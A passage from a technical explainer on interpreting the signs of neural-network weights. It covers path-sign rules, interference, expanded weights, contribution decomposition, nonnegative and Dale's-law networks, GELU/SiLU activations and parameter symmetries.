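| Features present | Correct | $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 0.3g)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(f + 0.3g)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(f + 0.3g - 0.3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $f$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Only $g$ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 |

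Negative interference causes an error only when $f$ and $g$ are both present. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, that is one input in 10,000. Positive interference causes an error whenever $g$ is present, which is one input in 100. A negative bias can cancel positive interference, as in the last column, but it also weakens the response to $f$ unless the weights grow to compensate.

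*Toy Models of Superposition* gives this as a reason why small networks store sparse features in opposite directions. In the extreme case, two features share a single dimension, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network reads them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. These are the two hidden units of the small network used throughout. Each input has a weight of −1 to the other's unit because the two inputs share one number. When both inputs equal 1, both units output zero.

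Hamblin and colleagues tested whether interference can produce false tension. They trained networks to output the absolute values of six inputs, nearly all of which were zero at any time. This takes two hidden units per input, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With 12 hidden units, each input excited only its own output, but with 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited other outputs. The inhibition was strong enough to keep those outputs off, so the networks still worked.

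Tension alone therefore doesn't show that there is interference, since some tension is necessary even without superposition. For example, a network can compute "exclusive or" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{\text{or}} - 2h_{\text{and}})$, where $h_{\text{or}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_{\text{and}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. When both inputs are 1, the excitation of 2 and the inhibition of −2 cancel, which gives the correct output of 0.

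In full-sized models, Hamblin and colleagues looked for images that produce tension in many features at once, since interference should affect many units. For 20 random units in each layer of InceptionV1, the images that most excited each unit were almost all different from one unit to another. The images with the largest attributions overlapped heavily in the deeper layers, and some were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. Many showed a single dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. This overlap fits superposition, but over a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a dog's face could be relevant to many deep units even without interference.

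### Telling the four apart

In all four cases, the contribution has the same sign as the weight, and so does the effect of raising the sender's activation. Pasting a Leonberger into a picture lowers the output, and so does turning up a noise sensor. We therefore can't use an experiment on the network alone to distinguish evidence from noise cancellation. We also need the bias, the data and sometimes a second network.

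| Job of the negative weight | Sender's link in the data to what the target detects | Target when all senders are at zero | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Negative | Usually off | Adding the sender's pattern to an exciting image lowers the target |
| Negation | Negative | On | Any one sender can lower the target without other excitation |
| Cancelling noise | Little or none | Usually off | The sender varies with an excitatory sender, and a wider network still needs the weight |
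| Suppressing interference | Little or none | Usually off | The need for the weight disappears when features no longer share units |

Negation is the easiest to recognise because the bias shows whether the unit is on by default. But a unit that is always active could supply the same constant excitation as a bias, so setting the senders to zero and running the unit is safer than reading the bias alone.

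To tell evidence from noise cancellation, we need to know what the target is supposed to detect. For a class score, the labels provide this, so we can compare the sender's activation on images inside and outside the class. A hidden unit has no labels, and its own activation is a poor substitute because the negative weight has already affected it. Real suppressors may also carry a little of the signal, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, so a weak correlation isn't enough to distinguish the two.

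Noise cancellation and interference are the hardest to tell apart, since $x_1 - x_2$ and $A - B$ are the same formula. Sensor noise is already in the input, so adding units doesn't remove it, whereas interference arises inside the network, and a wider network could avoid it by giving $f$ its own unit. But retraining a large model is expensive, and the new network may not contain a unit that matches the old one. Hamblin and colleagues expect that a clear account of inhibition in deep layers will have to wait for methods that separate the superposed features.

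## Units several layers from the output

Most units in a deep network have no weight connecting them directly to the output. They affect it only through other units, often along thousands of paths, so a label for such a unit has to combine the signs of many weights.

Along a single path, signs multiply. A unit that inhibits one of the target's inhibitors supports the target, just as two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. In the small network, where $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$, each input reaches the output along two paths:

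| Path | Weights | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$ | +1, +2 | +2 |
| $x_1 \to h_2 \to y$ | −1, −3 | +3 |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to y$ | −1, +2 | −2 |
| $x_2 \to h_2 \to y$ | +1, −3 | −3 |

Both paths from $x_1$ are positive, even though $x_1$ inhibits $h_2$. Increasing $x_1$ by one raises $y$ from 4 to 6 at (3, 1) and from −6 to −3 at (1, 3).

A distant unit has no single term in the target's pre-activation, so sensitivity is the easiest measure to work with. The chain rule of calculus gives the sensitivity of a target $t$ to the activation $a_u$ of an earlier unit $u$ as a sum over paths:

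$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial a_u} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod_{\text{connections}} w\Big)\Big(\prod_{\text{units in between}} f'(z)\Big).$$

The slope $f'(z)$ of a ReLU unit is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A path through ReLU units therefore contributes the product of its weights to the sensitivity if all of its units are on, and zero otherwise. The sensitivity of $y$ to $x_1$ is 2 at (3, 1), where only $h_1$ is on, and 3 at (1, 3), where only $h_2$ is on.

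### When all paths agree

If every path from $u$ to $t$ has a positive sign and every activation function along the way is nondecreasing, then increasing $u$'s activation never lowers $t$, whatever the network's input and however large the increase. If every path instead has a negative sign, increasing $u$'s activation never raises $t$.

To prove this, we need only the units on paths from $u$ to $t$, because no other unit can carry a change from $u$ to $t$. For any such unit $v$, all paths from $u$ to $v$ must have the same sign. If one were positive and another negative, extending both by the same path from $v$ to $t$ would give two paths from $u$ to $t$ with opposite signs, which contradicts the assumption. Let $s_v$ be the sign of the paths from $u$ to $v$, either +1 or −1, with $s_u = +1$.

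Now raise $u$'s activation and work forward through the network. The pre-activation of $v$ changes by

$$\Delta z_v = \sum_j w_{vj}\,\Delta a_j,$$

where the sum runs over the senders $j$ that the change has reached. Each of these senders also lies on a path from $u$ to $t$, so it has a sign $s_j$, and by the previous step its change is either zero or has that sign. The sign of $w_{vj}$ times $s_j$ is the sign of a path from $u$ to $v$, which is $s_v$. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or has the sign $s_v$, so the terms can't cancel. A nondecreasing activation function keeps the direction of the change. Repeating this unit by unit brings us to $t$, which has the sign that all the paths share.

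The proof doesn't require nonnegative activations, so it covers tanh and logistic units as well as ReLU. Nonnegativity still matters for removal, as it does for a single connection. If all paths are positive, setting a ReLU unit to zero never raises the target, but doing the same to a tanh unit may, because its activation can be negative.

A unit whose paths to the target are all positive is strictly supporting only if increasing its activation raises the target on at least one input. It has no effect on the target if every path runs through a ReLU unit that is never on.

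*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves the special case in which all weights are nonnegative. It also covers convolution, max pooling (which outputs the largest of its inputs) and skip connections (which add an earlier layer's output to a later one). None of these reverses a direction, so the more general result also covers them if we count a skip connection as a weight of +1.

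If the target is a class probability, the paths to the other classes' logits also matter. The direction of the unit's effect is certain if all paths to the class's own logit are positive and all paths to the other logits are negative.

### When paths disagree

If the output of the small network is instead $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$, the two paths from $x_1$ have products +2 and −3. Raising $x_1$ by one increases $y$ from 4 to 6 at (3, 1) but lowers it from 6 to 3 at (1, 3), so $x_1$ is indeterminate. Adding the two products gives −1, which wrongly suggests that raising $x_1$ lowers $y$ everywhere.

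Mixed signs don't always make a unit indeterminate. Let a sender with activation $e \ge 0$ excite a target directly with weight +3. Let it also excite an intermediate unit $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e - 1)$, which inhibits the target. The table gives the target's pre-activation for two sizes of the inhibitory weight:

| $e$ | $i$ | Inhibitory weight −1 | Inhibitory weight −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
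| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

With the weight of −1, the indirect path is too weak to outweigh the direct one, and the sender supports the target on every input. With −4, the target rises and then falls. All the signs are the same in both versions, so no rule based only on signs can distinguish them.

The data can also determine the label. Suppose $x_1$ is a day's highest temperature and $x_2$ its lowest. Then $x_1$ is never below $x_2$, so $h_2$ is always off. In the network with $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$, only the path with product +2 is ever active, so $x_1$ supports $y$ on every day that could occur. The label would be wrong if someone entered the two temperatures in the wrong order.

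### Counting attacks

Argumentation researchers have arrived at the same rule. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *CE-QArg*, ask how to change the base scores in an argument graph so that one chosen argument, the topic, reaches a desired strength. They first need to know which way to move each score, so they count the attacks on every path from an argument to the topic:

| Attacks on the paths to the topic | Label | Effect of raising the base score |
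|---|---|---|
| There is no path | neutral | none |
| Even number on every path | positive | never lowers the topic |
| Odd number on every path | negative | never raises the topic |
| Even on some paths, odd on others | unknown | may go either way |

An attack corresponds to a negative weight, so an even number of attacks gives a positive product. The guarantees in the last column hold for any scoring rule in which strengthening a supporter never weakens its target and strengthening an attacker never strengthens its target.

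In one example, a bank scores the argument for approving a loan. A high salary supports approval, and a risk of layoffs attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score attacks approval, and a record of late payments supports the credit argument. Layoffs and late payments are each two steps from approval, with one attack on the path, so both have a negative effect. Their Shapley-based importance scores are also negative, at −0.04 for layoffs and −0.0525 for late payments. The approval argument's final strength is 0.165, below the 0.5 needed to approve the loan.

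Yin and colleagues also give an example of an argument labelled "unknown" whose effect reverses. As its base score goes from 0 to 1, the topic's strength first rises and then falls, like the target with the inhibitory weight of −4. Because such arguments have no global label for the direction of their effect, the algorithm measures sensitivity locally in every round by changing the base score slightly and checking which way the topic's strength moves.

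Cycles also create ambiguity. If one argument attacks another and the second supports the first, a path can go round the loop any number of times, so it can contain an odd or an even number of attacks. The same ambiguity can arise in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other, but not in ordinary feedforward networks, which have no cycles.

A later paper extends the analysis to graphs with weighted edges, which include multilayer networks. In *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) measure how the topic responds to a small increase in the weight of one edge. They prove that the direction of the response is fixed if all paths onward from that edge have the same polarity, but they offer no such guarantee for mixed paths. In a network, the sensitivity to a weight is the sending unit's activation times the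 target's sensitivity to the receiving unit's pre-activation, so the result relies on activations never being negative. If the sending unit used tanh, its activation could be negative, and the direction could reverse even if all the paths had the same polarity.

In one experiment, the graphs imitate a network with 8 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, and each edge is a support or an attack with equal probability. When every possible edge is present, an input has 32 paths to the output, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all 32 have the same sign is $2 \times (1/2)^{32}$, or about one in two billion. Training doesn't set signs at random, but an input's paths in a densely connected network are still unlikely to all agree unless something strongly favors it.

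Yin and colleagues were able to steer the graphs without a guarantee that the labels hold everywhere. They adjusted the weights step by step, using the current sensitivities, and reached the desired strength in every graph they generated, including graphs with three hidden layers. Someone who only wants to change one output therefore doesn't need that guarantee.

### Multiplied-out weights

Researchers often want a single number for the link between two distant units in a trained network. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues compute "expanded weights" by multiplying the weight matrices of adjacent layers and ignoring the activation functions between them. Each entry of the result is the product of the weights along a path between two units, summed over all such paths. Virtual weights between features in language models are computed from similar products.

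Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the individual layers do. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to black-and-white patches surrounded by colour. Its strongest incoming weights come from several units that each distinguish black-and-white from colour. Multiplying out one more layer showed that, together, these units detect an absence of colour in the centre. The method is also useful for skipping "bottleneck" layers, which compress many channels into a few units that are hard to interpret one by one.

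Expanded weights fail for boundary detectors, such as unit 345 in layer mixed3b. These units detect boundaries between fine, high-frequency texture and smooth, low-frequency texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. They take input from high-low frequency detectors, which fine texture excites on one side and inhibits on the other. Unit 89 in conv2d2, an earlier unit that responds to fine texture, strongly influences those detectors. But its expanded weights to the boundary detector are close to zero because the contributions through detectors of the two orientations cancel, even though the unit both excites and inhibits the boundary detector, depending on the context.

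A simplified version shows why. Let $L$ and $R$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, and let

$$\text{boundary} = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - R) + \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L).$$

When both output weights in the small network are +1, the output is $|L - R|$, which changes by one for every unit change in $L$. The path products from $L$ are +1 and −1, so the expanded weight is zero. An expanded weight of zero can therefore mean either that two units are unrelated or that they have two strong links of opposite sign.

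Across one hidden layer, the average sensitivity over a dataset is the sum of the path products, each multiplied by the share of inputs on which its ReLU unit is on. If every unit is on half the time, the average is half the expanded weight. For the network with $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$, that gives −0.5, which is the correct average, but the sensitivity at any single input is either +2 or −3. Even when all path products have the same sign, the expanded weight can be too large. With $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$, the expanded weight from $x_1$ is +5, but the sensitivity is 2 or 3, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never on together.

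Voss and colleagues suggest three remedies: finding the largest sensitivity any input can produce, computing the sensitivity on a particular example, or sorting the sensitivities from many examples into a few typical cases. Sorting suits boundary detectors best, since they have two typical cases and an average hides both.

### Measuring contributions on each image

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply the example-by-example approach at a large scale, using a method called CODEC. They calculate how much each hidden unit raises or lowers a chosen output on a given image, then look for groups of units that contribute together.

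The calculation uses integrated gradients, a method that moves from a baseline input to the actual image in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the output's current sensitivity to that unit. The sum of these products is the unit's contribution. The contributions of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, except for small errors from the finite number of steps.

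In the network with $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$ and a baseline of (0, 0), the sensitivities stay constant along each straight line, so the sums are easy:

| Input | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 × 2 = +6 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | 1 × (−3) = −3 | 3 × 3 = +9 | 6 |

$x_1$ is positive in both rows and no weight has changed, but its contribution changes sign. Melander and colleagues warn that the sign of a contribution gives the unit's net effect on the output and shouldn't be taken for the polarity of a weight. A channel in a ReLU network can be highly active and still lower the output.

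The method was applied to ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLU units, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The target was the logit of each image's highest-scoring class. A channel in this network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a contribution was computed for each position, and the positive and negative contributions were summed separately.

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer and grew sparser with depth, so only a small share of the active channels mattered for any one prediction. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This link weakened steadily towards the output, where each channel's contributions leaned more towards one sign.

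Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both signs because edges and textures at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, and subtracting one from another removes the repetition. A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that an early channel has an enormous number of paths to the output, with mixed signs, and different paths are active at different positions, so the direction of its effect on a logit can vary by position. In the last layer before the class scores, a channel affects each logit through a single weight, so raising its activation moves that logit the same way at every position. Comparing a trained network with one whose weights have been shuffled might distinguish between the two explanations.

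The sign of a unit's contribution also depends on the target. If the target is each image's top class, a late channel with a fixed positive weight to "spider" and a fixed negative weight to "violin" can contribute positively on one image and negatively on another, without any path switching on or off.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the contributions found groups of channels, or "modes". The modes whose strength best tracked a class were used to select channels for that class. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best tracked "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise little besides black widows. Modes computed from activations instead of contributions needed more channels for the same effect.

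These removals are good evidence that the positive contributions are real, since removing a supporting channel should lower its target. They don't test the negative contributions, because the modes used only positive ones. Testing the negative ones would require removing channels with large negative contributions and checking whether the class score goes up.

In the deeper half of one vision transformer, removing the units whose activity best tracked a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues interpret this as evidence that some units represent a class while making the model less likely to predict it. These units were coordinates of the residual stream, which can be negative, so setting them to zero is harder to interpret than switching off a ReLU unit.

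### Networks with only nonnegative weights

One can build a network in which all paths must have the same sign, instead of measuring a unit's effect on every input. The most direct way is to forbid negative weights, which makes every path positive. If the activation functions are also nondecreasing, increasing a unit's activation never lowers the activation of any later unit. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) say such networks are appealing because evidence in them only accumulates.

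This restriction greatly limits what the network can compute. We have seen that a network of this kind can't compute "exclusive or", and the proof by Wang and colleagues shows how large the error must be. The output should be 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), but the network's output at (1, 1) can't be lower than at (1, 0). If the output at (1, 0) is within 0.5 of its target, it is above 0.5, so the output at (1, 1) is also above 0.5 and misses its target by more than 0.5. The network's largest error is therefore at least 0.5, however many units or layers it has, and a network that always outputs 0.5 does just as well by that measure.

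A deer that has to avoid toxic leaves illustrates the problem. If toxic leaves are either green and straight or red and curved, and edible leaves are either green and curved or red and straight, neither colour nor shape alone counts for or against eating a leaf.

The loss goes well beyond this one function. Suppose a network with nonnegative weights assigns an input to a class when its score exceeds a threshold. If an input belongs to the class, so does every input that is at least as high on all features. Wang and colleagues draw three consequences, which are easiest to picture with two features on a plane:

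- The boundary between the classes can never slope upwards. The network can't even learn "$x_1$ is greater than $x_2$", because that boundary is a rising diagonal.
- No class can fill a closed region, such as the inside of a circle, because moving far enough up and to the right must never take an input out of the class.
- Neither class can consist of separate pieces. Any two points in the class above the threshold are connected through the top right corner, and any two points below it through the bottom left.

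Biases don't help, because they shift boundaries without rotating them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this limitation may be one reason evolution largely replaced purely excitatory nervous systems. Some jellyfish still have such a system, and they can swim slowly while feeding and escape quickly when something hits them. They do this by adjusting the electrical properties of their cells instead of using inhibition, which suggests that living neurons can change their responses in ways that units with a fixed activation function can't.

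Changing the sign of one weight is enough to make "exclusive or" possible. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{\text{or}} - 2h_{\text{and}})$, the only negative weight is the −2, and it gives each input one positive and one negative path. Turning on either input must raise the output when the other is off and lower it when the other is on, so by the result on agreeing paths, any network of nondecreasing units that computes this function has paths of both signs from each input. More generally, inputs can't all have fixed labels in a network that computes a function where the direction of an input's effect depends on the other inputs.

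One way around this is to give the network each input twice, as $x$ and as $1 - x$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ equals $x_1 + (1 - x_2) - 1$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which computes "exclusive or" for inputs of 0 and 1, needs no negative weights on the doubled inputs. Each of the four inputs now has a fixed label. But raising $x_1$ lowers $1 - x_1$, so the effect of the original feature is as mixed as before. PIP-Net makes a similar compromise, with a nonnegative last layer but earlier layers that can use negative weights.

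### Dale's law

Dale's law (or Dale's principle), a milder constraint from biology, requires all the weights leaving a unit to share one sign. A ReLU unit that meets this constraint can be labeled excitatory or inhibitory as a whole, based on its direct effects on pre-activations.

Under the law, a path is positive if an even number of its sending units, including the first, are inhibitory, and negative if the number is odd. The same rule applies to argument graphs, where one counts attacks instead of inhibitory units.

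But the law doesn't guarantee that different paths have the same sign. In the earlier example with activation $e$, the sender is excitatory, the intermediate unit is inhibitory, and both obey the law. With an inhibitory weight of −4, the sender still lowers the target once $e$ goes above 1. An excitatory unit can therefore inhibit a target two steps away, as Sherrington's nerve fibres probably did.

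Dale's law doesn't limit which functions the network can compute either, at least when the inputs are nonnegative. We can replace each hidden unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and give one copy all the positive outgoing weights and the other all the negative ones. We can split the inputs the same way by adding a layer of units that pass them on unchanged. The new network computes the same function with about twice as many units. The "exclusive or" network above doesn't need any splitting, because both inputs and $h_{\text{or}}$ are already purely excitatory and $h_{\text{and}}$ is purely inhibitory.

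Networks that obey the law can compute "exclusive or", so the law can't guarantee fixed labels for units several layers from the output. More specific wiring rules might do better. In the cortex, excitation tends to be local and inhibition broad. Wang and colleagues speculate that local groups of mostly excitatory neurons behave like nonnegative networks, with inhibition connecting the groups, but they haven't yet tested the idea.

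### Splitting a network into two increasing parts

Zimmermann and Loho show that nonnegative weights are useful even for networks that weren't built with them. Any ReLU network $f$ can be rewritten as a difference $g - h$, where $g$ and $h$ have only nonnegative weights, so that neither can fall when an input rises. This needs no retraining and leaves every output the same. The basis is an identity for a single unit:

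$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

If $a$ is the total excitation and $b$ the total inhibition, both terms on the right can only grow as $a$ or $b$ grows. To apply the identity throughout a network, we represent each activation by a pair of numbers $(a^+, a^-)$ whose difference is the original activation. We also separate each weight matrix into the sizes of its positive entries, $W^+$, and of its negative entries, $W^-$. A layer then computes

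$$z^+ = W^+a^+ + W^-a^-, \qquad z^- = W^-a^+ + W^+a^-,$$

and passes on the pair $\max(z^+, z^-)$ and $z^-$. A negative weight no longer subtracts anything. It sends a quantity across from one stream to the other.

For the network with $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$ and nonnegative inputs, the result is $g = 5\max(x_1, x_2)$ and $h = 3x_1 + 2x_2$:

| Input | $g$ | $h$ | $y = g - h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
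| (4, 1) | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| (2, 3) | 15 | 12 | 3 |

Raising $x_1$ by one always adds 3 to $h$. It adds 5 to $g$ when $x_1$ is the larger input, and nothing while it remains the smaller. So $x_1$ supports both streams on every input but is still indeterminate for $y$. The paths from $x_1$ to $y$ differ in sign only because of the final subtraction.

The split also preserves information that ReLU discards. A unit with excitation of 1 and inhibition of 3 has the pair (3, 3), while a unit that received no input has (0, 0), so an explanation based on the streams can distinguish them.

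Because nothing cancels inside the streams, their values can become very large in a deep network. Zimmermann and Loho limit the activations by shifting both streams by the same amount, which leaves their difference unchanged. They also reduce the sensitivities by an amount that depends on a setting $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the sensitivities are essentially those of the nonnegative streams, while at $\alpha = 0.5$ they are multiples of the original network's.

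They used the streams to make heatmaps of the pixels that matter for a prediction, and tested the heatmaps on 566 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. The table gives results for the image classifier VGG16 using SplitGrad, their simplest method, which averages the adjusted sensitivities over a layer's channels. The pointing score is the share of images in which the highest-rated pixel lies on the object. The other row gives the share of the total rating that falls on the object.

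| Measure | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.35$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing score | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.401 |
| Share of rating on the object | 0.543 | 0.605 | 0.617 | 0.449 |

The best maps come from blending the original sensitivities with the purely nonnegative ones. The purely nonnegative sensitivities do much worse than the original ones, so the gain can't come from monotonicity alone. On VGG16, the main method, SplitCAM, reached a pointing score of 0.938, compared with 0.887 for the best existing method tested. On ResNet18 the lead was negligible, at 0.972 against 0.971. These tests check whether a map highlights the object, which it can do without giving any unit the right sign.

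Signs from one stream alone would be of little use anyway, because the split isn't unique. Adding $10x_1$ to both $g$ and $h$ leaves $y$ unchanged but makes $x_1$ look far more supportive in each. The original network determines only the difference between the two sensitivities, which is the ordinary sensitivity of $y$.

The streams are easier to interpret when training gives them separate roles. Zimmermann and Loho trained small networks on handwritten digits, with each network built as the difference of two networks with nonnegative weights (in one version, everywhere except the first layer). They gave the subtracted network, $h$, the inverted image, in which ink and background are swapped. In the version they illustrate, the sensitivities of $g$ highlighted strokes present in the digit, and those of $h$ highlighted missing strokes. Since a missing stroke is bright in the inverted image,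 $h$ rises when the stroke is absent and lowers the score. Each stream has a fixed direction and a meaning that a person can state, at least for digits. Zimmermann and Loho leave extending the explanation methods to transformers as an open problem, because attention, softmax and GELU don't fit the identity for ReLU.

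## Activation functions that take negative values

Most modern language models use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Both functions give small negative outputs for negative pre-activations, so the sign rule for nonnegative activations doesn't apply to them.

There are four common functions to consider. Tanh runs from −1 to 1. Leaky ReLU leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant $\alpha$, such as 0.01. The other two multiply the pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1:

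$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *Deep Network Approximation* (2023) defines Swish for any positive $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, it is also called SiLU.

The output of each function always has the same sign as its pre-activation. The contribution and the weight therefore have opposite signs on exactly those inputs where the sender's pre-activation is negative. The functions differ in how large these reversed contributions can get:

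| Function | Output at −0.5 | Output at −1 | Output at −5 | Lowest output | Largest reversed contribution through a weight of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | −0.46 | −0.76 | −1.00 | just above −1 | just under 2 |
| Leaky ReLU, $\alpha = 0.01$ | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.05 | no limit | no limit |
| GELU | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.000001 | −0.17, at $z \approx -0.75$ | 0.34 |
| SiLU | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.28, at $z \approx -1.28$ | 0.56 |

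A tanh unit's reversed contributions can be as large as its ordinary ones. A leaky ReLU unit's reversed contributions have no upper limit, but it needs a pre-activation of −100 to output −1. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that SiLU's output is negative for every negative pre-activation but approaches zero when the pre-activation is very negative. GELU behaves the same way. For both functions, reversed contributions are therefore largest when the pre-activation is slightly below zero and almost vanish when it is far below. For Swish in general, the lowest output is $-0.28/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ brings the function closer to ReLU.

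With GELU and SiLU, a single reversed contribution is small compared with that of a strongly active unit, but a layer has thousands of units. For example, 1,000 units that each output −0.1 through a weight of +0.02 lower the target by 2 in total.

We could restore the sign rule by measuring each activation relative to the function's lowest output instead of zero. GELU's lowest output is −0.17, so its measured activation would never be negative. But a unit with a pre-activation of −10 would then contribute 0.17 times its weight, even though it outputs almost exactly zero. This method doesn't work for Leaky ReLU, which has no lowest output.

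The rule for paths that agree in sign can also fail with GELU and SiLU, because it requires activation functions that never decrease. GELU falls from −0.004 to −0.16 as its pre-activation rises from −3 to −1. If a unit has a positive weight to a GELU unit, which has a positive weight to a target, raising the first unit can therefore lower the target. The effect is weak, because GELU's slope never falls below about −0.13 and SiLU's never below about −0.10.

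### Is the sign a fact about the function?

Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. If a connection's weight is positive in some of those sets and negative in others, its sign is a matter of convention.

This is the case for tanh. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, we can reverse a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing any output:

$$2\tanh(x - 1) = -2\tanh(1 - x).$$

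At $x = 0$, the left unit outputs −0.76 and the right unit outputs +0.76, but both contribute −1.52. The sensitivity to the unit's activation changes from +2 on the left to −2 on the right, because a rise in the right unit's activation corresponds to a fall in the left unit's. The sign of a path through the unit stays the same, because the incoming and outgoing weights both change sign.

For a tanh unit, path signs and contributions measured from zero are properties of the function, but the sign of the outgoing weight is a convention. A layer of ten tanh units can be written in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways that differ only in these signs. In a SpArX graph, flipping a tanh unit would turn all of its outgoing supports into attacks.

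Logistic units have nearly the same symmetry, even though their outputs are always positive. A logistic unit's output at $z$ is 1 minus its output at $-z$, so with $s$ for the logistic function,

$$2s(z) = 2 - 2s(-z).$$

The constant 2 can go into the receiving unit's bias. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call functions of this kind "constant-odd", meaning a constant plus an antisymmetric function. The sign rule holds in both versions of the network. In one, the unit detects a pattern that counts for the target, so the connection is supporting. In the other, it detects the pattern's absence, which counts against the target, so the connection is opposing. Similarly, a yes/no feature for sex can use 1 for women or 1 for men.

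The two classical symmetries of ReLU networks, by contrast, do not change the sign of any weight. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) describe them in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*: swapping units within a layer and rescaling a unit's weights by a positive factor. No change to a unit's outgoing weights can compensate for reversing the signs of its incoming weights.

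Other symmetries could still exist. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that nearly every ReLU architecture has a whole region of parameter settings that the function determines up to the classical symmetries. Their result requires the input and hidden layers to have at least two units each. But they also constructed networks with further redundancy in which no unit can be removed. The function therefore fixes the signs in many ReLU networks but not necessarily in all.

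For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues identify what stays fixed under the symmetries they study. Each ReLU unit has a boundary, the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. The fixed quantity is a sum over all units that share a boundary, where each unit contributes its outgoing weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights and bias.

The sum measures how sharply the output bends at the boundary. In the small network with $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2$, both units have their boundary at $x_1 = x_2$, and both incoming vectors have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the sum is $2\sqrt{2} - 3\sqrt{2} = -\sqrt{2}$. It is negative because the graph bends downwards, with $y$ rising by 3 per unit of $x_1 - x_2$ below the boundary and by only 2 above it.

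If a ReLU unit shares its boundary with no other unit, the sign of its outgoing weight determines how the output bends at that boundary, upwards if the weight is positive and downwards if it is negative.

### Units that fire on the opposite inputs

The side of the boundary on which a unit is active is less certain than the direction of the bend. ReLU, GELU and Swish can all be written as $f(z) = z\,g(z)$, where $g(z) + g(-z) = 1$ away from zero. For ReLU, $g$ is 0 on the negative side and 1 on the positive side. For GELU it is $\Phi$, and for Swish it is the logistic function of $\beta z$. Substituting gives

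$$f(z) - f(-z) = z\,g(z) + z\,g(-z) = z.$$

For example, SiLU gives 1.76 at $z = 2$ and −0.24 at $z = -2$, and the difference is 2. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) states the identity for SiLU and GELU and stresses that it is exact. For leaky ReLU, the difference is $(1+\alpha)z$.

Multiplying by an outgoing weight $w$ and rearranging gives

$$w f(z) = w f(-z) + w z.$$

The unit $f(-z)$ has the opposite incoming weights and bias. It can replace $f(z)$ and keep the same outgoing weight, provided that something else supplies the linear term $wz$. For example,

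$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 2(x-1).$$

At $x = 3$, the left side is 4, and the right side is 0 from the unit plus 4 from the linear term. At $x = 0$, the left side is 0, and the right side is 2 from the unit plus −2 from the linear term. Someone who looked only at the unit on the right would conclude that low values of $x$ support the output, but the unit only cancels the linear term there.

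When two units share a boundary, a linear term can even reverse an outgoing sign. Since $h_1 - h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, the small network's output is also

$$y = 2h_1 - 3h_2 = 3(x_1 - x_2) - h_1.$$

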